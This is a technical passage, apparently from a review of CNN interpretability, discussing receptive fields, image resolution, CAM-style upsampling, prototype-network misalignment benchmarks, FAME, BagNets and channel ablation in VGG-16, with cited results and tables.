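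Each of the stricter scores has its own bias. The share of the patch that lies on the object favours tiny patches, since nine pixels of fur would score 100%. The share of the object covered favours huge patches, and the whole photograph would always score 100%. Intersection over union penalises patches that are too small or too large, but it is a fair test only if the neuron should respond to the whole object. A layer 7 patch that framed a bear's head exactly would score at most 16% against the whole bear.

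For neurons that detect parts, the share of the patch that lies on the object seems the most useful of the three measures, provided one compares it with random patches of the same size. For random patches in the example, this share rises only from 0.22 to 0.43 between layers 3 and 9, whereas their chance of touching the object rises from 0.26 to 1. Checking whether a patch fits a particular part would require outlining the parts in the test images as well as the whole animals.

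### One object at two resolutions

Receptive fields have a fixed size in pixels, so the layer whose field best fits a part of an object depends on the image's resolution. Suppose the 100-pixel bear has a head 30 pixels wide. In the 224 × 224 image, the closest match is a layer 6 field, which is 32 pixels wide. If the same photograph is 448 × 448, the head is 60 pixels wide and the matching field is in layer 8. A layer 6 field then covers only 28% of the head's area, perhaps enough for an ear. At 112 × 112, the head is 15 pixels wide, and the closest match is a layer 4 field, which is 14 pixels wide.

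| Image width | Head | Best-fitting layer | Field | Share of image covered by a layer 10 field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 112 | 15 | 4 | 14 | 67% |
| 224 | 30 | 6 | 32 | 17% |
| 448 | 60 | 8 | 60 | 4.2% |

No fixed range of layers therefore suits every image. Layers 5 to 7 may work well for an animal of a certain size at 224 pixels, but the same animal photographed from twice as far away would need earlier layers.

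These matches use theoretical receptive fields. In the middle layers of AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues measured fields about half as wide as the theoretical ones. If the same were true of VGG-16, a 30-pixel head would need a theoretical field of about 60 pixels, so the best match would be layer 8 instead of layer 6. With a 448-pixel image, it would be layer 11.

Resolution also affects the patch classifier, because patches from layers 5, 6 and 7 must be enlarged by factors of 5.3, 4 and 3.2 per side to match its 128-pixel training crops. Enlarging the smallest from 576 pixels to 16,384 adds no detail. Lengerich and colleagues also resized all patches to one size before training their small network. This makes a nose that fills a layer 3 patch look as large as a face that fills a layer 9 patch, so the classifier loses size as a clue to what a patch shows.

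Cutting the patch from the original photograph, before it was reduced to 224 pixels, would probably make the patch easier to label, but it would also show details that VGG-16 never received. If the original was 1,120 pixels wide, a 24-pixel patch would correspond to a region 120 pixels wide, and a user might see a clear pupil where the network received only a dark smudge.

### Resizing changes the activations

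Getting more precise patches from deep layers is not as simple as enlarging the input. The original VGG-16 cannot take a larger input without changes to the network, because its fully connected layers accept only one size of feature map. Networks that average each channel before computing the class scores accept almost any input size, but resizing the input changes the network's behaviour as well as the geometry.

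Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, studied this in ResNet-50. The usual training procedure cuts a random region out of each photograph and stretches it to 224 × 224 pixels. The region can be as small as 8% of the photograph, so objects often appear enlarged. For testing, the usual procedure shrinks the whole photograph and keeps the central square. If an object is *r*<sub>train</sub> pixels wide in training and *r*<sub>test</sub> pixels wide in testing, then

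$$\frac{r_{test}}{r_{train}}=\sigma\cdot\frac{K_{image}}{K_{train}}$$

Here σ is the width of the random region as a share of the photograph's width, *K*<sub>image</sub> is the width of the test photograph after shrinking, and *K*<sub>train</sub> is the width of the training crop. The second factor is about 1.15, and σ ranges from 0.28 to 1. The average ratio is about 0.80, so a typical object looks a fifth smaller at test time than in training.

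Enlarging the test images corrects this. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 77.0% at the training size of 224 pixels to 78.4% at 288, but fell to 76.6% at 448 pixels and to 29.4% at 64.

Touvron and colleagues distinguish the convolutional layers from the averaging that follows them. If the image grows by including more of the surrounding scene, a unit on the bear still receives the same pixels and keeps its value, except near the borders. Enlarging the bear itself changes the pixels the unit receives, and its value can change unpredictably because convolution has no built-in way to recognise a pattern at another scale.

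The averages depend on the size of the feature map even when the individual units behave normally. At 224 pixels, ResNet-50 averages 7 × 7 values per channel, and 0.5% of the averages are zero. At 64 pixels, it averages only 2 × 2 values, and 29.8% are zero. After a ReLU, an average is zero only if every value in it is zero, which is more likely with 4 values than with 49. The share of averages above 2 also rises, from 1.2% to 11.9%. The last layers did not learn to handle such values. When Touvron and colleagues briefly retrained the end of the network at 320 pixels, accuracy at that size rose from 78.3% to 79.8%.

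This limits what the two-resolution example can show. At 448 pixels, a layer 8 field fits the bear's head, but the layer's filters may have learned patterns that occur in larger structures at 224 pixels. The fit shows that layer 8 units could take in the whole head and little else, but not that they respond to heads. Enlarging the image may also change rankings based on activations, so a researcher who does this to get smaller patches may end up explaining a different computation, and perhaps a different classification.

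### Which layers contribute at each resolution

Resolution also changes which layers contribute most to classification. Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Size Matters* by training networks on images of different sizes. They attached a simple classifier, called a probe, to each layer to predict the image's class from that layer's output alone. If probes become more accurate from one layer to the next, the later layer has made the classes easier to separate.

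They trained ResNet-18 on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 at three sizes. Enlarging these images adds no information.

| Image width | Accuracy | Layers that improved the probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 84.64% | mainly the first two thirds |
| 224 | 92.79% | spread most evenly |
| 1,024 | 86.77% | mainly the second half |

Richter and colleagues tested whether image size or object size was responsible by placing the 32-pixel pictures at random positions on a black canvas 160 pixels wide. The layers behaved much as they had for plain 32-pixel images. When they instead stretched the pictures to 160 pixels, the work was divided among the layers very differently. Object size therefore seems to determine which layers are useful, and image size matters because larger images usually contain larger objects. However, a black canvas contains no clues about the object, so the result might be weaker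 when the background does, as with a bear surrounded by snow.

In networks with a single path, such as VGG-16, the receptive field roughly predicts where the useful layers end. Richter and colleagues found that probes hardly improved from the first layer whose input already has a receptive field larger than the image. In VGG-16 with 32-pixel images, layer 7 has a receptive field of 40 pixels, so the first such layer is layer 8, which is where they saw the unproductive layers begin.

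*Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) proposes predicting unproductive layers from the field size and image resolution alone, so that a designer could remove them or change the fields before training. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) gives the condition for layer *l* as

$$r_{l-1}\geq I$$

where *I* is the width of the image. In networks with several paths, *r* is the smallest field that any of the paths gives. The paper calls the analysis an oversimplification, but cites experiments in which removing such layers did not reduce accuracy.

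For 224-pixel images, no convolutional layer in VGG-16 meets this condition, because the widest receptive field is 196 pixels. Layers 10 to 13 may therefore contribute a lot to the classification of a polar bear. APPLE leaves them out because their patches are hard to interpret, so a user who sees only patches from layers 5 to 7 cannot tell what the later layers add.

For the small images of people, however, leaving out layers 12 and 13 probably loses little, because a layer 11 receptive field is 132 pixels wide, larger than the image in both directions.

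### Sharper images in reinforcement learning

Richter and colleagues enlarged images without adding detail. Trumpp and colleagues instead rendered 16 video games at widths from 48 to 112 pixels, so larger images also contained more detail. The networks' 141-pixel receptive field was about 220% of the image width at 64 pixels and about 125% at 112.

Impala and Impoola have the same convolutional layers, but Impala passes every value in the last feature maps to the next layer, while Impoola first averages each channel. Impoola improved steadily with resolution, but Impala's scores peaked at 80 pixels and then declined in the standard test. The largest gains came in games such as *Dodgeball* and *Starpilot*, where the player has to track small moving objects. Games with large, static obstacles gained little.

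In *Starpilot*, Trumpp and colleagues also computed the gradient of the chosen action with respect to the pixels. They counted a pixel as influential if its gradient exceeded a tenth of a near-maximum value. When the image resolution rose from 64 to 112 pixels, the share of influential pixels in Impoola fell from about 28% to 18%, and those that remained were concentrated on the player's ship, enemies and projectiles. The share hardly changed in Impala.

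Part of this drop may be geometric, because the higher-resolution image has three times as many pixels. If the influential region had stayed the same size in pixels, its share of the image would have fallen from 28% to 9%. It fell only to 18%, so the region roughly doubled in pixels. But receptive fields can't be the whole explanation for the drop, because both networks have the same ones and only Impoola became more focused.

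Direct changes to the receptive field also had mixed results. Replacing 3×3 kernels with 5×5 kernels doubled the field to 281 pixels, but reduced scores at 64 pixels and gave no benefit over the original network at 96. Adding a fourth block of layers, which gave a field of 301 pixels, did help Impala. Trumpp and colleagues suspect that it helped mainly by shrinking the last feature map, which reduced the number of weights in the next layer. These experiments involved choosing actions rather than tracing neurons, but they suggest that higher resolution can make the evidence behind an output more localised if the rest of the network can use the extra detail.

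### Middle and deep layers in agricultural networks

If middle layers respond to simpler patterns than deep ones, their neurons should be easier to describe. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, using five sets of agricultural photographs and four network architectures. One of these was VGG-16, where they examined conv3_3, conv4_3 and conv5_3 (layers 7, 10 and 13).

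Dalal and colleagues cut five 20 × 20 patches from fixed places in the image, one at the centre and one near each corner. They enlarged each patch to the network's input size and ran it through the network by itself, instead of tracing neurons back to the image. They treated each channel as one neuron by averaging it over all positions.

For each patch, the researchers also calculated standard measures of edges, texture and other properties. For up to 50 channels per layer, a program then looked for a rule that separated patches that activated the channel strongly from those that activated it weakly. A rule might require a texture measure to lie within a given range. The researchers tested the rules on the 30% of patches they had set aside. A rule passed if the patches that fitted it activated the channel significantly more than the others did, with at least a medium-sized difference.

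Of the 48,013 rules tested, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. The average pass rate was 40.2% in the middle layers, 26.9% in the next group and 12.0% in the deep layers. Part of this decline comes from the choice of measures. Dalal and colleagues asked a language model which properties to test in which layers, so they tested edge statistics and Gabor filters, the two most successful groups, only in the middle layers. The table shows three groups that they tested at every depth.

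| Property | Middle | Middle to deep | Deep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamura texture (coarseness, contrast, direction) | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Chebyshev–Fourier (spatial frequencies) | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |
| Moments of brightness (such as mean and variation) | 17.5% | 11.8% | 7.4% |

The decline from the middle to the deep layers remains when the same properties are compared, so it isn't just a result of the language model's choices. It is smaller for Tamura texture, where the deep layers reached about 60% of the middle layers' rate, compared with 30% in the overall averages. The measures also favour simple patterns, so a deep channel that responds only to diseased leaves might have a clear meaning but match none of the measures.

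The enlargement makes the comparison between layers harder to interpret. Stretching a 20-pixel patch to VGG-16's usual 224 pixels enlarges it 11.2 times. A conv3_3 receptive field of 40 pixels then covers fewer than 4 pixels of the original patch, while a conv5_3 field of 196 pixels covers between 17 and 18. The networks were trained on whole photographs, in which such blurred, enlarged textures would be rare. The deep layers may have had low pass rates partly because the patches lacked the features those layers detect. The results therefore lend some support to using middle layers to label simple visual properties, but they don't show that patches traced from those layers would match the object better.

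An earlier study of the same kind of patches, summarised by Dalal and colleagues, raises a different problem for the object localisation score. On WeedCrop, a set of photographs with two classes, crops and weeds, networks classified 85.6% to 92.4% of the small patches correctly, although most contained little or none of the plant. Random guessing would give 50%, and unequal class sizes explain only part of the difference. If a network uses the soil to tell crops from weeds, a method that traces its important neurons to the soil has worked correctly, but the score counts those patches as failures.

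## Patches drawn from deep feature maps, 2019–2026

APPLE leaves out the deepest layers because their patches are too large to label. Many other methods for locating a classifier's evidence start from the last feature map, where the receptive fields are widest, but still produce fairly small regions because they ignore the receptive field. They stretch the feature map to the size of the image (upsampling) and treat each cell as representing the pixels beneath it.

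### A 32-pixel cell and its receptive field

CAM, the method that Konam and colleagues compared with APPLE, works this way. Grad-CAM, from 2017, extends it to networks such as VGG-16, in which several layers separate the last feature map from the class scores. In place of CAM's class weights, it uses the gradient of the class score *y* with respect to each channel's values, averaged over all *Z* positions:

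$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_k(i,j)}$$

It then adds up the weighted channels, sets negative totals to zero and upsamples the result.

Networks that take 224×224-pixel images often end in a 7×7 feature map, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels (224/7 = 32), or 1,024 pixels. The table compares this area with the theoretical receptive field of a unit in the same map.

| Network | Theoretical field (pixels a side) | Area of field ÷ area of cell |
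| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 212 | 44 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 178 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 789 |

In ResNet-34, the receptive field of every position contains the whole image, so any pixel could affect any of the 49 cells. The effective receptive field is narrower but still much wider than a cell. *Dead Pixel Test* gives a standard deviation of about 64 pixels for ResNet-50. If the influence follows a Gaussian centred on the cell, only about 4% of it comes from pixels inside the cell.

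In a ResNet, each cell's midpoint is offset from the centre of its receptive field. The first layer has a 7×7 kernel with padding of 3, and the other wide kernels are 3×3 with padding of 1, so none of them moves the first field centre away from pixel 0. The field centres therefore lie at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on to 192, while the cell midpoints lie at 15.5, 47.5 and so on to 207.5. As a result, ordinary upsampling puts a ResNet's evidence about half a cell too far down and to the right. VGG-16 doesn't have this problem because its pooling layers shift the first field centre to 15.5.

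### Why upsampling often works

In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the shortcut's success to translational equivariance, meaning that if an object moves across the image, its activations move across the feature map in the same direction. They report that upsampled maps do fairly well in tests of whether they identify the real causes of a classification, although no theory justifies the upsampling.

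Equivariance means that a unit's evidence keeps the same offset from the unit, but that offset need not be zero, so equivariance alone does not justify the shortcut. For example, in a one-dimensional layer whose kernel has the weights (1, 0, 0), each unit copies the value to its left. After ten such layers, a unit's value comes entirely from the pixel ten places to its left. Moving the image still moves the feature map by the same amount, but the pixel beneath the unit has no effect on it.

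Researchers may have gained confidence in the shortcut from networks that label every pixel of an image. Those networks train on a correct label for each location, so they learn to make each cell describe the pixels around it, whereas a classifier gets only one label for the whole photograph. Mucsányi and colleagues note that CAM maps tend to take on the shape of the receptive field. In DeepLab, a network with dilated convolutions, the maps have a checkerboard pattern even when the object is in one place.

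### How ProtoPNet draws its boxes

Prototype networks build the shortcut into their explanations. ProtoPNet, from 2019, classifies a photograph by comparing it with learned prototypes, which are feature vectors that represent parts such as a bird's head:

1. The convolutional layers produce a feature vector for each position.
2. For each prototype and position, the network calculates the distance *d* between the prototype and the feature vector and turns it into a similarity, log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + η)), where η is a very small number.
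3. It keeps each prototype's highest similarity.
4. It adds up these similarities to get the class scores. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others.

To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet upsamples its similarity map and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 10% of pixels with the highest values.

Ten per cent of a 224 × 224 image is about 5,018 pixels, so the box always covers at least roughly the area of a 71 × 71 square. A prototype that depended on one eye would get a box this large, and one that depended on the whole photograph could too. The box's size is therefore a poor guide to the size of the region the prototype used.

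### Changing only what lies outside the box

If the box contains everything that a match depends on, changing the rest of the photograph should have no effect. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, turned this into a test. Let *s*(*x*) be a prototype's similarity map for the image *x*, and let *x̄* be any version of *x* that differs only outside the highlighted 10%. They define spatial misalignment as the largest change that any such version can cause:

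$$\Delta=\max_{\bar{x}}\lVert s(x)-s(\bar{x})\rVert$$

A value of 0 means that nothing outside the highlighted pixels matters.

Nobody can try every possible change, so they searched for a damaging one. For each test image, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and used the gradient of that similarity to alter the pixels outside the box in the direction that lowered it. They repeated this 40 times, changing each pixel by at most 0.01 per step and 0.4 in total. Such a change is called adversarial. A better search might find a more damaging change, so the results are lower bounds on the misalignment.

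They compared the original and altered images with these measures:

- **Location change** is 1 minus the intersection over union of the old and new boxes.
- **Activation change** is the relative fall in the prototype's highest similarity.
- **Rank change** is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that match the image better than this one.

They also recorded the fall in classification accuracy. The test images came from CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs in 200 classes. All the networks used a ResNet-34 for their convolutional part. The figures are averages of three training runs.

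| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, altered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

All four models are misaligned, but the boxes usually don't move far. If a 71-pixel square shifts sideways by *t* pixels, its intersection over union with the original is (71 − *t*)/(71 + *t*). ProtoPNet's location change of 24% corresponds to a shift of about 10 pixels, and ProtoPool's 31.8% to about 13. The averages could still include a few boxes that moved far across the image.

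The activation changes are hard to compare between models because they depend on how each model calculates similarity. With ProtoPNet's formula, if the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity falls 25%, from 2.40 to 1.79. If the distance grows from 1.0 to 1.1, the similarity falls only 7%. TesNet instead projects the feature vector onto the prototype. Sacha and colleagues suspect that this projection is why TesNet did so well, since it did about as well when they trained it without its special loss terms.

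The benchmark also favours large boxes. If a prototype's highest values are scattered, the box around them may cover most of the photograph and leave few pixels for the search to change. The prototype could then score well even though its box is nearly useless for showing where it responds.

### Training with masks

Sacha and colleagues tried to reduce the misalignment in two ways. The first adds a penalty during training. The network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region blacked out, and the penalty grows with the difference between the two similarity maps. The second, masking augmentation, covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images. The table gives the results for the best version of each model.

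| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, altered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% | 78.0% |

ProtoPNet improved the most, and ProtoPool barely improved. None of these versions lost accuracy on the original images, but some others did. ProtoTree's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 72.4% with the largest penalty and masking augmentation. The second pass also lengthens training by an average of 40%.

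On the bird photographs, much of ProtoPNet's improvement came from the random rectangles, which add almost no training time. Without the penalty, they reduced the activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and the rank change from 13.5 to 1.8, and accuracy on the original images rose to 78.6%. On Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs, the rectangles alone barely reduced ProtoPNet's activation change, from 28.4% to 28.3%, while adding the largest penalty cut it to 1.3%. The rectangles alone therefore can't be relied on for a new set of images.

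Replacing ResNet-34 with VGG-16, without either remedy, lowered ProtoPNet's activation change to 7.0% and its rank change to 1.2. Accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 71.0%. Sacha and colleagues think the activation and rank changes were smaller probably because VGG-16 has narrower receptive fields, but the two networks differ in other ways too.

### The objection that adversarial changes are artificial

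Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge that an upsampled map can miss the responsible pixels entirely, but they consider such cases "pretty artificial". The benchmark is arguably artificial too, because ordinary photographs don't contain patterns optimised to disturb a network. The search may also add a pattern that suppresses the prototype instead of removing evidence that the match depended on, so a match based entirely on pixels inside the box in the original photograph could still fail after the attack. The changes may also be noticeable, since a change of 0.4 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white would be easy to see.

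This is a good reason not to read the scores as the share of evidence outside the box. ProtoPNet's activation change of 23.7% doesn't mean that 23.7% of a typical match came from the background. But one effective change outside the box is still enough to refute the claim that the box contains everything that matters.

Measurements made without an attack also suggest that the boxes are too small. Using bird photographs, *Dead Pixel Test* reports a standard deviation of about 97 pixels for the effective field of ResNet-34. If the influence is Gaussian, a 71-pixel square in the middle of the image accounts for about 14% of the influence from the whole image, far less than half. The measurement is an average over all channels of a standard ResNet-34, and training as a prototype network may change it.

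The wide receptive field makes misalignment possible, but the similarity function and training seem to determine how much of it occurs. ProtoPNet and TesNet both used ResNet-34, and so had the same theoretical receptive fields, but their rank changes were 13.5 and 2.9. Adding random noise of the same strength outside the box would be a useful control. If the noise had little effect, the high scores would mainly reflect sensitivity to optimised patterns.

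### Driving one position to zero

*FAME* (Feature Activation Map Explanation; Zhang and Günther, 2026) finds the source of an activation by optimising changes to the image instead of testing a box. It starts from one position in a feature map and changes the image until the activation there approaches zero. It then takes the pixels that had to change the most as the source.

If *a* is the list of all the channels' values at the chosen position, the loss is the sum of their absolute values, ‖*a*‖₁. Each step moves the image *x̄* against the gradient of this loss, which FAME divides by its largest absolute value:

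$$\bar{x}\leftarrow\bar{x}-\eta\,\frac{\nabla}{\max|\nabla|}$$

With η = 1/255, the pixel value with the largest gradient changes by one brightness level per step and the others change by less. After 500 steps, FAME takes the absolute difference between the new and old images, converts it to greyscale, blurs it with a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels, and scales the result to a maximum of 1. Because the loss combines all channels, the map describes a grid position rather than a single unit.

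In a photograph of a bear, some positions in ResNet-101's last feature map traced back to a small part such as the head or an ear, while others traced back to much of the body and the background. Zhang and Günther also compared three face recognition networks of different depths on a face in profile. In the shallowest network, each position traced back to a fairly fixed area nearby. In the two deeper ones, positions along the top of the feature map traced back to the middle of the face. They conclude that the assumption behind CAM fails for deeper networks.

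The evidence for this conclusion is visual and comes from a few sample images. Zhang and Günther don't measure, across a large set of photographs, how far the changed pixels lie from each position, so their results don't show how common distant sources are.

The method's scaling and number of steps may also make the maps look wider. The scaling gives every map a maximum of 1, so a weakly active position over a plain background gets as bright a map as a strongly active one. In tests with different numbers of steps, the maps stabilised between about 75 and 200 steps, and going beyond 300 mainly added background. The main experiments used 500 steps.

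FAME's maps for class scores were tested on 5,000 ImageNet images. The test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much the classification worsens, so a higher score is better.

| Share of pixels removed | Grad-CAM | FAME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.267 | 0.425 |
| 30% | 1.035 | 1.150 |
| 50% | 2.256 | 2.167 |

FAME was clearly better at finding the most important 10% of pixels, but its advantage had disappeared at the top 50%. One would expect this if upsampled maps are too coarse but roughly in the right place.

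FAME is also slow. Tracing all 49 positions of a 7×7 map with 500 steps each takes 24,500 backward passes per image. Zhang and Günther note that fewer, larger steps give similar pictures in less time.

### How influence can be both central and distant

Luo and colleagues found that influence concentrates near the centre of the theoretical field, which seems to contradict FAME's distant sources. Much of the conflict comes from measuring distance in different units. ResNet-101 has a theoretical field of 971 pixels and an effective field with a standard deviation of about 60 pixels, which is a small fraction of the theoretical field but almost two cells in a 7×7 map.

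The edge of the image explains part of the shift towards the middle. The positions in the top row of ResNet-101's last feature map have fields centred on the top row of pixels, so half of each field lies above the image. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ, the average distance of the remaining half from the centre is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

With σ = 60, this is 48 pixels. The average influence on a top-row position therefore comes from the second row of cells, even if the network has learned nothing unusual. The same effect should occur in the face recognition networks, although their dimensions differ.

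The effective field also differs from FAME's map because it is usually an average over many images rather than a map for one photograph. Averaging blurs distant sources, which may be on the left in one photograph and on the right in another, into a smooth hump. In addition, a single gradient describes only the first tiny change, while FAME continues making changes. In the earlier pooling window with the values 0, 0, 7 and 13, FAME would first reduce the 13, and once it fell below 7, the gradient would move to the 7. FAME can therefore find backup evidence that a single gradient misses, and this evidence may be far from the centre.

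A unit's influence can thus be highest near the centre on average while a particular activation depends on something several cells away.

### Gaussian upsampling

The simplest remedy changes only the upsampling. Bilinear upsampling, the usual method, fills in each pixel from the nearest cells. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, instead spread each cell's value over the image as a Gaussian the size of the effective receptive field. If *L*ᵢⱼ is the value of a cell centred at (*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ), the value of the pixel at (*x*, *y*) is

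$$L(x,y)=\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}\exp\left[-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma_X^2}-\frac{(y-y_j)^2}{2\sigma_Y^2}\right]$$

The gradient of VGG-16's last 14×14 feature map (conv5_3), measured over many images, closely fits a Gaussian with standard deviations of 31.8 pixels horizontally and 33.4 vertically. The calculation with equal weights gave 26.5 pixels, which is only about a fifth too low.

A single cell with a value of 1 now contributes 0.60 to a pixel 32 pixels to the side and 0.13 to one 64 pixels away. With bilinear upsampling, the contribution reaches zero after 16 pixels.

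Kim and colleagues combined this with a second change. Their method, Extended-CAM, keeps a separate gradient for each position, whereas Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions. They tested both changes on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 by keeping the half of pixels with the highest values and masking the rest. The table gives the average fall in the network's confidence, so lower is better.

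| Method | Bilinear upsampling | Gaussian upsampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 47.9% | 43.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| Extended-CAM | 79.2% | 39.9% |

Gaussian upsampling made Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, slightly worse. Kim and colleagues explain that averaging the gradient already smooths the map, so a Gaussian smooths it a second time, whereas Extended-CAM has no other smoothing. This is plausible, but it weakens the case that the Gaussian works because it matches the receptive field, since any suitable amount of blur might work as well.

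The remedy takes little compute and needs no retraining, but it can't trace a particular activation. It applies the same Gaussian to every cell in every photograph, so the map becomes wider without showing whether an ear or a patch of grass was responsible.

### Networks whose patches are exact

Another remedy is to build a network whose units have theoretical receptive fields small enough to serve as the patches. Pixels outside the patch then cannot affect the unit, whatever the weights or the image, so neither an attack nor a long optimisation can find one that does.

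Yang and colleagues built a network without padding that has this property, with 289 possible patches of 95 × 95 pixels. The network averages its last feature map before the classifier, so a CAM value gives a patch's exact contribution to the class score. They select patches in order of this value and skip any whose intersection over union with an already selected patch is 0.3 or more. This avoids the near-duplicates that may affect APPLE's top five.

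They then passed the selected patches to a ResNet-50, which they had trained further on such patches. It classified 71.59% of ImageNet images correctly from one selected patch, compared with 58.50% from one randomly placed patch. With five patches, the accuracies were 75.65% for selected patches and 70.81% for random ones. Unlike the object localisation score, this comparison shows that the selected patches are more useful for classification than random patches of the same size.

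The patches are coarse. Each covers 18% of the image, and the method doesn't show which part of the patch mattered. Removing the padding also underrepresents the edges. A pixel in the corner of the image belongs to only one of the 289 patches, while one in the middle belongs to 144, so an object near the edge has fewer chances to contribute. Wider fields would make both problems worse. With a field of 200 pixels and the same spacing, only 16 patches would fit, all nearly identical.

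In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) made the receptive fields much smaller. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s with most 3×3 kernels replaced by 1×1 kernels, which limits the receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version. The network scores each patch separately for every class and averages the scores. It ignores where the patches lie, so a picture of five loose wheels would give more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

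BagNets ranked the correct class among their top five for 80.5% of images with 17-pixel fields, about the same as AlexNet, and for 87.6% with 33-pixel fields. VGG-16 reached 90.1% in the paper's tests. The loss of accuracy is surprisingly small, since a 33-pixel patch is barely larger than one cell of a 7×7 map and covers 2.2% of the image. At least on ImageNet, 33-pixel fields are enough to get close to VGG-16, which limits the conjecture by Araujo and colleagues that good recognition needs a large field. BagNets were also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images a second compared with 570, because they shrink their feature maps less.

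The exact patches showed that BagNets often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up. They also mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of a sliced green cucumber at the top of the picture. As with the soil in WeedCrop, the object localisation score would count the fingers as a failure.

### Whether exact patches explain other networks

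Using a BagNet's patches to explain VGG-16 requires evidence that the two networks use similar regions. Brendel and Bethge tested this by masking the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels that a BagNet rated highest, about 13% of the image. Masking the squares rated highest by the 17-pixel BagNet reduced VGG-16's average probability for its original answer to 0.151. When they selected the squares using maps computed from VGG-16 itself, the probability fell to 0.369 with the plain gradient and 0.162 with DeepLIFT, the best of the four methods they tried. For ResNet-50, the average probability fell to 0.263 with the BagNet and 0.379 with the best of the other four methods.

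They also tested whether distant parts of an image interact. They divided each image into squares and replaced a quarter of them with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. They then compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. In a BagNet, the two are equal if the squares are far enough apart. In VGG-16, the two were strongly correlated for squares more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks showed more interaction.

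This test involves no optimised changes, and its results agree with Zhang and Günther's view that deeper networks combine more distant evidence. It also suggests that treating a deep feature map as a set of local patches distorts VGG-16 less than a ResNet. But both tests measure the final classification, and two networks can depend on the same ear while using very different hidden neurons to detect it. A BagNet's patches can therefore show which parts of a photograph probably matter to VGG-16, but they can't be used to trace one of VGG-16's neurons.

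## Ranking and tracing neurons by their contribution to the output, 2018–2026

Tracing VGG-16's neurons starts with choosing neurons that affected the classification. APPLE's four original measures can't guarantee this, because a neuron can have large activations and large outgoing weights without affecting the chosen class.

Suppose two neurons feed the class scores directly. Neuron A has an activation of 10, a weight of 0 to "dog" and a weight of 0.5 to each of ten other classes. Neuron B has an activation of 2, a weight of 4 to "dog" and no other connections.

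| Neuron | Activation | Sum of outgoing weights | Contribution to "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 × 0 = 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

The network predicts "dog" with a score of 8, while each of the other classes scores 5. Both the activation and the weight sum rank A first, but removing A leaves the dog score at 8, while removing B reduces it to 0. Removing A would still raise the *probability* of "dog", because that probability depends on all the class scores. Any ranking therefore depends on which output one measures.

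### Removing channels

The most direct way to measure a neuron's effect is ablation: set its output to zero, run the rest of the network as usual, and see what changes. If *S* is the class score and *a*ₖ the output of channel *k*, the effect is

$$\Delta_k = S - S_{a_k=0}$$

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), an early study of this kind, reports that removing one unit hardly changes a network's overall accuracy but significantly lowers its accuracy on some classes. An average over all classes therefore hides most of what a unit does.

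In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured how removing channels (which they call units) affected a network's accuracy on each class. They used a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and removed channels from conv5_3 without retraining. For each class, they tested how well the network could tell that class from all the others, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They ranked the channels on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on separate validation images.

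For "ski resort", the four most important channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Channels removed from conv5_3 | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

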